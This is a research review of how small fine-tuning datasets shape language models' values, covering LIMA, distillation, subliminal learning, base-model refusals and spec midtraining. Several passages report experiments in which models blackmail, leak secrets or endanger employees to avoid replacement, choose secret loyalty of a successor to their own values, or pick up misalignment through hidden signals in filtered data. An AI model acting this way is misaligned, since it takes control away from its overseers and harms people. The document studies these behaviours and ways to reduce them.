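Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a task in bits without counting the model's weights or what a developer spent to produce them. The small-data argument omits the same spending by counting only examples. Its second premise, that nothing important was paid for elsewhere, is false if it covers all spending, because every fine-tuned model starts from a pretrained one. It is harder to determine how much of the earlier spending produced the dispositions that the examples bring out.

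### An account for LIMA

Zhou and colleagues documented the source of every example, so LIMA's costs are easier to trace than most.

| Cost | What LIMA used |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.4 trillion tokens and about a million processor-hours, which Meta spent on LLaMA |
| Writing the answers | About 614,000 tokens by volunteers on websites and 67,000 by the researchers |
| Selecting the answers | Votes and moderation on the websites, automatic filters, and hand-picking from Reddit |
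| An aligned teacher | None |
| Judges | The researchers, who chose the final version by hand; ChatGPT and GPT-4 only graded finished models |
| Fine-tuning | About eight processor-hours |

Volunteers wrote about 90% of the answer text in LIMA's training data, and more than half of that text comes from wikiHow articles. The researchers' own 200 answers come to roughly 50,000 words. LIMA had no preference data in the usual sense, but it benefited from Stack Exchange users' votes on answers. Those users had already done some of the work that OpenAI paid contractors to do.

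Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can't explain LIMA's success, because no aligned model wrote or selected LIMA's training answers.

### Answers and judgements from aligned models

Many other small-data models did have teacher models. Alpaca was trained on answers by DaVinci003, and Vicuna, another early assistant based on LLaMA, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Hugging Face's Zephyr used ChatGPT's dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, then preference pairs that its developers made from responses scored by GPT-4. OpenAI had trained all these teachers with human feedback, so its contractors' judgements influenced the smaller projects' models even though those projects had not hired any contractors.

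A small dataset can depend on a second aligned model when that model helps select its examples from a larger set. ChatGPT graded examples for AlpaGasus, and GPT-4o graded them for STAR-1. Large developers also use several models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba among those that generated its fine-tuning data.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured what student models learn from ChatGPT's output. They collected nearly 90,000 ChatGPT dialogues and answers, mostly from public websites, and used up to 150 million tokens of this text to fine-tune models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

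The students had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time, the student 81%, and ChatGPT on a second try 83%. But the students had not become more knowledgeable. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, a student compared two machine-learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the student's content was completely wrong.

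The students did acquire some of ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text when trained on more imitation data, and they learned to decline requests in a similar way. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a developer with an equally good base model can copy the persona of another company's model without paying for the annotation behind it. Bhatia and colleagues found that models trained on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, also took on its neutral stances.

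This counts against the second premise for models like Alpaca, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the manner and caution they copied. It gives some support to the premise that abilities are harder to instill, because the same data changed the students' persona without adding to their knowledge. However, narrower data did improve a narrow ability. After training on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% on Natural Questions, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

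A student model trained on a teacher's output might have done as well without a teacher. Harada and colleagues found that LIMA's examples, most of them written by people, worked about as well as the same number of machine-written ones. For general helpfulness, a teacher seems mainly to save labour. That comparison doesn't cover training sets like STAR-1, in which the teacher reasons about safety policies. The teacher's earlier training may contribute much more there.

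### Traits that filters cannot find

A teacher can also pass on traits that a reader would not find in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They kept 10,000 outputs that contained only numbers and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

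They repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure computer code, and also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded 56% of these because the answer was wrong or another model flagged signs of misalignment. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder.

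The effect depends on the two models having the same or very similar starting parameters. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, and an OpenAI developer has said they share a starting point. Qureshi (2026), summarizing an interview with study co-author Owain Evans, compares the hidden pattern to a fingerprint specific to one model. Changing the teacher's favourite animal slightly changes how it writes numbers, and a student that learns to write numbers the same way partly reproduces the change in the teacher.

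Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. The idea is easiest to see for a student that minimizes its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta_0$ and training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student's first step towards that output is in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. To compare this with the teacher's own change, take the inner product:

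$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the input is about, the student therefore never initially moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction unless $J\delta$ is exactly zero. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because its $J$ is different.

The number of examples and their visible content are therefore both unreliable measures of what a student learns from a closely related teacher. This matters most when a company trains a model on its own earlier outputs, as Anthropic has done by having Claude rewrite responses for Claude's training. This effect is unlikely to explain Alpaca or Vicuna, because their base model, LLaMA, did not share an origin with OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues tested only a few traits and leave open which more complex ones can pass to a student this way.

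### What base models could already do

LIMA had no teacher model, but its base model may have learned much of an assistant's behaviour from human text. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the prompts from LIMA's dataset and trained models on the answers alone. The Llama 2 7B model trained this way still won 43% of comparisons with a version trained on both prompts and answers (50% would mean equal quality). The base model without fine-tuning won 2%.

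The base model could evidently already match answers to requests. In about 80% of test pairs, it gave the correct answer to a request a higher probability than a good answer to some other request, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did. But it gave both answers a low probability compared with other continuations. A model trained only on poems could still write recipes on request, and it won 23% of comparisons with the fully trained version. Applying three hand-written rules to the base model, with no training, worked about as well (24%). The rules gradually made the model more likely to end its answer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

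Refusal also appears before fine-tuning. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained only on responses can recognise and reject unsafe requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models in a simple dialogue format. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by common phrases such as "I cannot", so the rates are approximate.

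One of the three was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a smaller relative of LIMA's base model. Its web data predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, refused with long moral explanations. A commenter suggested that a base model predicts more scruples from an "assistant" than from a "henchman", a pattern it could plausibly learn from human writing.

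These refusals are fragile. Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses more often after Chen and colleagues trained it on LIMA's examples. So a thousand examples can weaken a disposition from pretraining as well as bring one out.

### Chatbot text in newer base models

Base models since LLaMA have probably been trained on much more text by and about chatbots than LLaMA was. Hugging Face tracked how often seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "as a large language model", appeared in successive web crawls for *FineWeb*, a large collection of web text it published in 2024. Their frequency stayed about the same until early 2023 and then rose steeply. People use these expressions too, so the count can't show how much of the text ChatGPT wrote.

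Aligned models also help choose pretraining text. Hugging Face had the assistant version of Llama 3 70B grade about 500,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on the grades. It used the classifier to filter out 92% of the collection, leaving a pretraining dataset called FineWeb-Edu.

Some developers now deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage, which follows the main pretraining run and uses a smaller amount of carefully selected text. Its 100-billion-token mixture includes 1.1 billion tokens (1.45 million documents) from a fine-tuning dataset called Tülu 3 and 5 billion from Flan, an older collection of instructions. It also includes reasoning traces from other companies' models. The developers added this data to prepare the model for instruction tuning, and they tested candidate mixtures partly by fine-tuning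 the resulting models and measuring how well they worked as assistants.

According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), data in the style of supervised fine-tuning makes up almost 14% of the pretraining data for a model called Soofi, or about 3.2 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the amount of text Meta used to pretrain LLaMA. Most of Soofi's fine-tuning-style data covers science, mathematics and engineering, but the general portion has 454 billion tokens, about 600,000 times as many as LIMA's dataset. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has a similar share of this kind of data in its pretraining.

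Fine-tuning such a model on a thousand examples doesn't give a result comparable with LIMA's, because the model has already been trained on a million or more examples of the same kind. Often nobody outside the company knows how many. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. They can improve on a benchmark even when researchers reward their answers at random, which should only happen if their earlier training contained something very similar to the test. The book says this kind of contamination confounded many early studies of reinforcement learning on Qwen models.

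Instruction data in pretraining does not explain all small-data results. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included any. Training on LIMA's answers without the prompts worked equally well, and the model won 44% of comparisons against its fully trained counterpart. This result and LIMA itself are good evidence that ordinary text can prepare a model to become an assistant. The instruction data in newer models' pretraining mainly makes it harder to tell how much of a later improvement came from the thousand fine-tuning examples.

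### Text about AI and later alignment

Pretraining text can also influence how a model expects an AI to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

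The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The bad option always offered something useful, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The first group of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those. The second group was based on textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for it.

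| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The effect of the bad documents was small and didn't carry over. The textbook results are the stronger evidence because the documents covered the article questions very thoroughly, with about 2,800 good examples per question on average.

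All four models then received the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with the good documents. The conversations included 150,000 safety examples, but these mostly covered misuse and toxic content, while the test covered deception, power seeking and similar risks. So learning to refuse dangerous requests did little to teach the models, for example, to accept being shut down. Surprisingly, the model with the bad documents ended up better aligned than the one with ordinary text.

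The choices are weak evidence about values as defined here. Each question takes one turn and has two options, and a model loses nothing by picking the good one. The models were also too small to work as agents, and the researchers trained each version only once. But the experiment shows that the same post-training can produce quite different assistants depending on their base models' pretraining data. The number of examples needed to reach a given standard therefore depends on both the examples and the base model.

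### Costs shared with capabilities

A defender of the small-data argument can reply that pretraining isn't a cost of alignment. Companies pretrain models to make them capable, and would pay for most of the same text and computing even if they didn't care about values. The cost of alignment would then be only the extra spending it requires, which for LIMA was very little.

This is the right way to count for a developer who already has a base model, and the results of Tice and colleagues fit it fairly well. They got most of the benefit by adding good documents only near the end of pretraining. A model that received 500 million tokens of them in the final 1% of its base training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that received them throughout. Each full training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so at the same average speed the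 last 1 billion tokens (half of them ordinary text) would take about 36. The developer would also have to generate the documents and accept a small loss of ability. The late-trained model scored 47% on MMLU, against 53% for the one with ordinary text, but the average loss across seven tests was only about two points.

The reply doesn't show that values are simple, since a small amount of information can be enough to select something complex that a model has already learned. It also applies to abilities such as mathematics, which a few hundred bytes can bring out, so values would take no less information to instill than the abilities that might make a model dangerous.

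Fine-tuning can also take far more data for a commercial product than it did for LIMA, which had 13 examples of refusals. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports about 135,000 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning alone, including translations into six languages. NVIDIA may not have needed that many, because machine-written examples are cheap and the developers had little reason to look for the minimum. Still, they used far more than a thousand examples even though they had a strong base model.

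The training cost is shared only as long as models get their abilities from text that also teaches them about people. Leike has noted that reinforcement learning already plays a much larger part than it did in 2022. If developers came to rely mainly on practice with checkable tasks and used much less human writing, they might have to pay separately for text that teaches a model what people approve of. Without that text, the model would have learned much less for a thousand fine-tuning examples to bring out.

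## Telling style, stance and value apart

Pretraining may give a base model a disposition that a small dataset can bring out, but the small-data argument holds only if that disposition is a value rather than just a manner. Three tests would help tell them apart. A value should hold when the style of the conversation changes, extend to topics the training examples did not cover, and predict what the model does when acting on it conflicts with something else, such as following an instruction or pleasing the user.

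Suppose a man asks an assistant to correct the spelling in a letter to his bank. He wants the bank to move his savings into a fund that promises 10% a month, recommended by a friend he met online. A polite assistant would correct the spelling, compliment the clear wording and wish him luck. A caring assistant might be curt, and the man might resent its answer, but it would tell him that the fund looks like a fraud and that he should not send the letter yet.

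One such warning would not show that the model cares about its users. To apply the first test, a developer could tell the model to be brusque, or rewrite the man's message in a cheerful or formal tone, and check whether the model still gives the warning. For the second, the developer could change the letter's subject from money to something else, such as a plan to stop taking a medicine. For the third, the man could add that he wants spelling corrections and no comments, so that a warning would go against his instructions. The model would also have to give no warning about ordinary letters, because if it warned everybody, it would have learned only a habit of warning.

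In practice, a model can be polite without being caring. The first version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a test that added personal remarks to factual and medical questions. Without these remarks, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. A caring assistant would be at least as careful with a sad user as with anyone else.

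### How fast stances change

Stances are easier to measure than values, and Bhatia and colleagues tracked them throughout training. At regular points, they put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of eleven topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. In symbols, the average stance that they treat as the value of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a topic $T$ is

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,],$$

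where $x$ is a question on the topic, $y$ the model's answer, and $p$ the probability that GPT-4o gives to a stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose).

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca. With WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, the same model's probability of taking a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

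The stance changed quickly, but the dataset was not small. The model went through about 256,000 WildChat conversations three times, so 9% of the steps covers more than 60,000 conversations. The stance could have shifted much earlier, because the researchers saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps and the 9% point is probably the first copy they tested.

Preference training usually changed stances less. The researchers trained the fine-tuned models further on two standard preference datasets, using three methods. In the reported results for abortion, immigration and climate change, most probabilities moved by less than 0.15, although one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. The researchers attribute the small changes to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style, and so provided little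 training signal for changing stances.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained the WildChat version of the small Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. The model's probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 when the supporting responses were the preferred ones. When the researchers reversed the labels, its probability of opposing immigration rose by 0.46. The dataset averages only about 860 prompts per topic, so a fairly small number of clear contrasts can change a model's stance substantially. The training method also matters, since reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model had almost no effect on this model's stance on immigration, even with the same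 pairs.

### Whether a stance is a value

These experiments show how quickly training can change what a model says about a topic, but they are weaker evidence about values. Some of the measured changes may not even be changes of opinion. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral ones and found that 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. The answers came from ChatGPT, which often declined to give opinions. A model trained on them could learn a stock refusal, which would change its measured value on immigration even if it had learned nothing about how to weigh the interests of migrants and residents.

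Two thirds of Alpaca's relevant examples were supportive, and the lean held across topics. Bhatia and colleagues link this to the tendency of machine-written training data to be overly agreeable. A model that learns to support whatever a question is about has learned something that extends to new topics, as a value should, but is closer to agreeableness than to a view about immigration.

The study leaves the third test open, because the model gives up nothing by taking a stance. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire about values with their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and found that the two matched only weakly. The models also differed more in their answers than in their choices, which were almost perfectly correlated between any two models. The human participants showed a similar gap. We don't usually conclude that such people have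 no values, so the gap alone can't show that a model has none, but it does show that a questionnaire is a poor way to predict conduct.

Asking a model to think first doesn't reliably make its dialogue match its stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) covers 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and wrote what they would say. The dialogue often departed from the stated values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than correcting the reasoning that came before it.

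According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), earlier studies together show that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. A priority that appears in multiple-choice answers may therefore not appear when the same model uses tools over many steps.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

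The first test, whether a value holds when style changes, is hard to apply because values and styles usually arrive together. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, link them deliberately and then separate them. A model reads a series of choices that a user has made between two AI assistants. Every chosen assistant has the same value and the same surface feature, so either could explain the choices. The model then has to predict the user's choice between two assistants with the features swapped. One set of questions works like this:

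| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harming others and gives frequent updates | Corrects past errors and gives few updates |
| Test question | Avoids harming others and gives few updates | Corrects past errors and gives frequent updates |

The benchmark uses eleven values, including honesty, justice and respect for tradition, and twenty surface features that crowd workers rated as shallow. The model is given 5, 20 or 40 examples, in which the value and the feature always agree. In the test question, the model has followed the value if it predicts that the user will pick the first assistant, and the feature if it predicts the second.

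Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in 30% of cases. A model with no leaning would score 50%. Scores ranged from 23% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 40% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). In three of five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the smaller one followed the value more often. Respect for tradition was the only value the models followed about half the time, and honesty was among those they followed least.

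Extra examples made no practical difference. The models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest and 30% with 20 or 40 examples. This makes sense, because each new example fits both explanations as well as the last one did. Fine-tuning data can be ambiguous in the same way, even when it contains only preferences about cheese.

In a follow-up on about 1,300 questions, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the user's underlying values when these conflicted with shallow preferences. The average rose only to 33%. Asking the models to write a short rationale before answering lowered it to 25%, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. When the researchers stated which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for human participants. The models could therefore recognize a value in a description, but they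 had trouble inferring it from a user's choices or gave it too little weight.

The low scores call for some caution. Since both explanations fit the examples, predicting the choice that follows the feature isn't clearly a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that the value is not always the more reasonable guess. The explicit instruction removes most of this ambiguity, but the models still followed the feature about two thirds of the time. The wording may also have favoured the features, because the researchers told the model that wrote the descriptions never to name the values but let it name the features. Human participants saw the user's value stated outright, so their results don't show how well people would do on the test itself. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

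Even a perfect score would be limited evidence for the small-data argument. The benchmark tests whether a model can infer a user's values from examples in a prompt. The fraudster who befriended the man in the invented case would also need this skill. The benchmark doesn't test what a model learns from fine-tuning, or what the model itself values.

### Training on one value at a time

If fine-tuned models lean towards surface features in the same way, datasets like LIMA's are badly designed for teaching values, because Zhou and colleagues wanted good answers in a uniform style. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave a fine-tuned version of their test to future work. Two later studies come close to such a test by training models on one value at a time.

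In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) define values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text. They sorted existing preference data into sets for fifteen values, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, and trained eight models on each set. They then counted how often the target value appeared in answers to 6,360 prompts about political topics.

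A larger dataset did not reliably make a value appear more often. When models were trained on a value and also instructed to express it, justice appeared in about half of the answers, averaged across models, after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in about 14% after training on 15,758 pairs.

For models that were already assistants, an instruction to express a value had far more effect than training. Training alone raised the average share of answers in which Mistral's assistant expressed the target value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the instruction raised it to 42.9%. If a sentence in the prompt can have such an effect, a model expressing a value in its text is weak evidence that it holds that value.

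The training also changed behaviour it did not target. The models became more inclined to validate the user's feelings whichever value Arora and colleagues chose, including honesty. Training for honesty or empathy made them refuse more harmful requests, although the examples did not come only from safety datasets. Training for creativity reduced these refusals more than training for violence or deception did.

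Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use a stricter measure in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when the user hopes for praise, from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained copies of four base models, each copy on a single value, using either 4,000 preference pairs or responses to about 5,000 prompts. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions.

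Let $a$ be a model's average score for acting on a value in these conflicts before the training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ its score afterwards. The effect of the training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has a $G$ of 0.5, because training closed half the gap between its old score and a perfect score.

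Training on a value made the models more likely to act on it in these conflicts, and the effect was consistent. This is better evidence of a learned value than a change of stance is, because following one value means going against another. It also suggests that a few thousand examples are enough to change a model's priorities, at least in written scenarios where its choice has no consequences.

Training on one value also shifted others. Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the base model's internal activations when it wrote responses for and against each value predicted these effects much better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. A developer therefore can't tell from a dataset's "honesty" label which other dispositions it will strengthen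 or weaken.

They also tested whether a model returns to its trained values after a reply that violates them. They trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, inserted a violating reply into the conversation as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Models were more likely to return to the trained values when those values had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no significant effect. A small dataset may therefore instill a more robust disposition when the base model already represents the target values similarly.

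Neither study separates a value from the style of the examples used to instill it. An experiment could do this by fine-tuning a model on examples in which every honest answer is formal and every misleading one is casual, then testing it in casual conversations where honesty would disappoint the user.

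## Why the same examples can teach different values

A dataset in which honesty always comes with formality can't determine which of the two a model learns. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many values, a problem called underdetermination, so which one a model learns must depend on something else. LIMA's examples, for instance, fit both a disposition to help users and a disposition to please them, since the two seldom conflict in a how-to article. In 2026, several teams tested whether explanations can determine which value a model learns, either in documents that the model trains on beforehand or in the examples themselves.

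### Several goals can fit the same training

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the problem for any system that learns from data. Training searches for parameters that give a model a high score on the training data. Two sets of parameters may both score well but behave differently in new situations. Which set the search finds depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design makes more likely) and on chance, such as the random values the parameters start with. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the resulting model is still competent in a new situation but pursues a goal the developer did not intend.

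In one example, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions like $j + o - 6$. Every expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before answering. When the researchers then gave Gopher "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" The samples fitted the intended rule of asking for missing values, but they also fitted a rule of asking at least one question before answering.

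More varied training can keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. In one simple game, agents earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, went back to collecting apples.

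To see why variety matters more than quantity, suppose that training chooses between two values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, according to Bayes' rule. After a dataset $D$ of prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid D)}{P(v_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, v_1)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, v_2)}.$$

Examples that are equally likely under both values leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. An example nine times as likely under $v_2$ divides the odds by nine, and three such examples divide them by 729. Neural networks follow this rule only loosely, but it suggests that a developer can either change the odds before fine-tuning or add examples on which the two values disagree.

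### Model Spec Midtraining

A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers usually teach a spec through demonstrations of that behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on varied machine-written documents discussing the spec and the reasons behind it, then on the demonstrations. The idea has a precedent in *Tell, don't show* (2023), which reports that statements of fact in training data influence how a model generalizes.

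Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may care about affordability, may like American things, or may just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents and ordinary instruction tuning, but no cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

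An independent team got less consistent results. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They point out that documents praising affordability can make a model favour cheap things directly, whatever examples follow. To separate this from any effect on what the examples teach, they calculated

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

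where each $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value after the training named. A positive result means that the documents and the cheese conversations did more together than the sum of their separate effects. Six of the twelve results (two values in six models) were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the combined effect appeared for the pro-American value but not for affordability. The team ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Documents can evidently change what a set of examples teaches, but at this scale the effect is unreliable.

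### From chat examples to agents

Li and colleagues also tested their method on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action by a model working as an agent. An Anthropic study made this problem widely known in 2025. In its staged scenarios, some models blackmailed people to avoid being replaced, at rates of up to 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In Li and colleagues' tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

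These tests come closer to measuring a value than a questionnaire does, because a model that behaves well in them has to accept being replaced. They also differ greatly from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of single chat exchanges. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

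The comparison method, based on a technique called deliberative alignment, was fine-tuning on conversations in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

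Even when the examples contained no written reasoning, training on documents before fine-tuning beat the comparison method on both models. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, the advantage held up on Qwen2.5, which took harmful actions in 3% of cases with the documents and 48% without. On Qwen3 the advantage was small (11% with the documents and 14% without).

Li and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning data the documents could replace by keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varying the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of harmful actions. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 trained without the documents caught up with the version trained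 on them. Both then had rates close to zero, so the test was too easy to distinguish them. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit of the documents may disappear in models that receive a lot of reasoning training.

Model Spec Midtraining greatly reduces the number of demonstrations, but it may not reduce the total amount of training text by much. Given the range tested, a fortyfold reduction means replacing at least 50,000 examples with 1,250. If the examples were about as long as LIMA's, 50,000 of them would contain some 38 million tokens, roughly as many as the midtraining documents.

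The content of the spec also affected the results. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many more specific ones, making it as long as the spec with explanations. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. The explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety policies to justify doing harm, which Qwen2.5 did in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations.

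### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic found the same weakness in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in these scenarios. Almost all of their harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough when people used models mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to agents.

The researchers considered whether other parts of the training had accidentally encouraged blackmail. They concluded instead that the safety training had left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if that training was the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training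 chats fitted a rule against answering harmful requests and a general reluctance to do harm equally well.

To cover the missing situations, the team generated scenarios very similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not take the harmful option. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to only 15%.

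The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, adding instructions that described, for example, an AI that is deeply opposed to deception and lets humans make the final decision. They removed these instructions before training. The model made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of the new set cut the rate to about 3%, and expanding that version to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

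A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens worked equally well. In its conversations, a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains that the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude never controls tools or faces a threat of replacement in these conversations.

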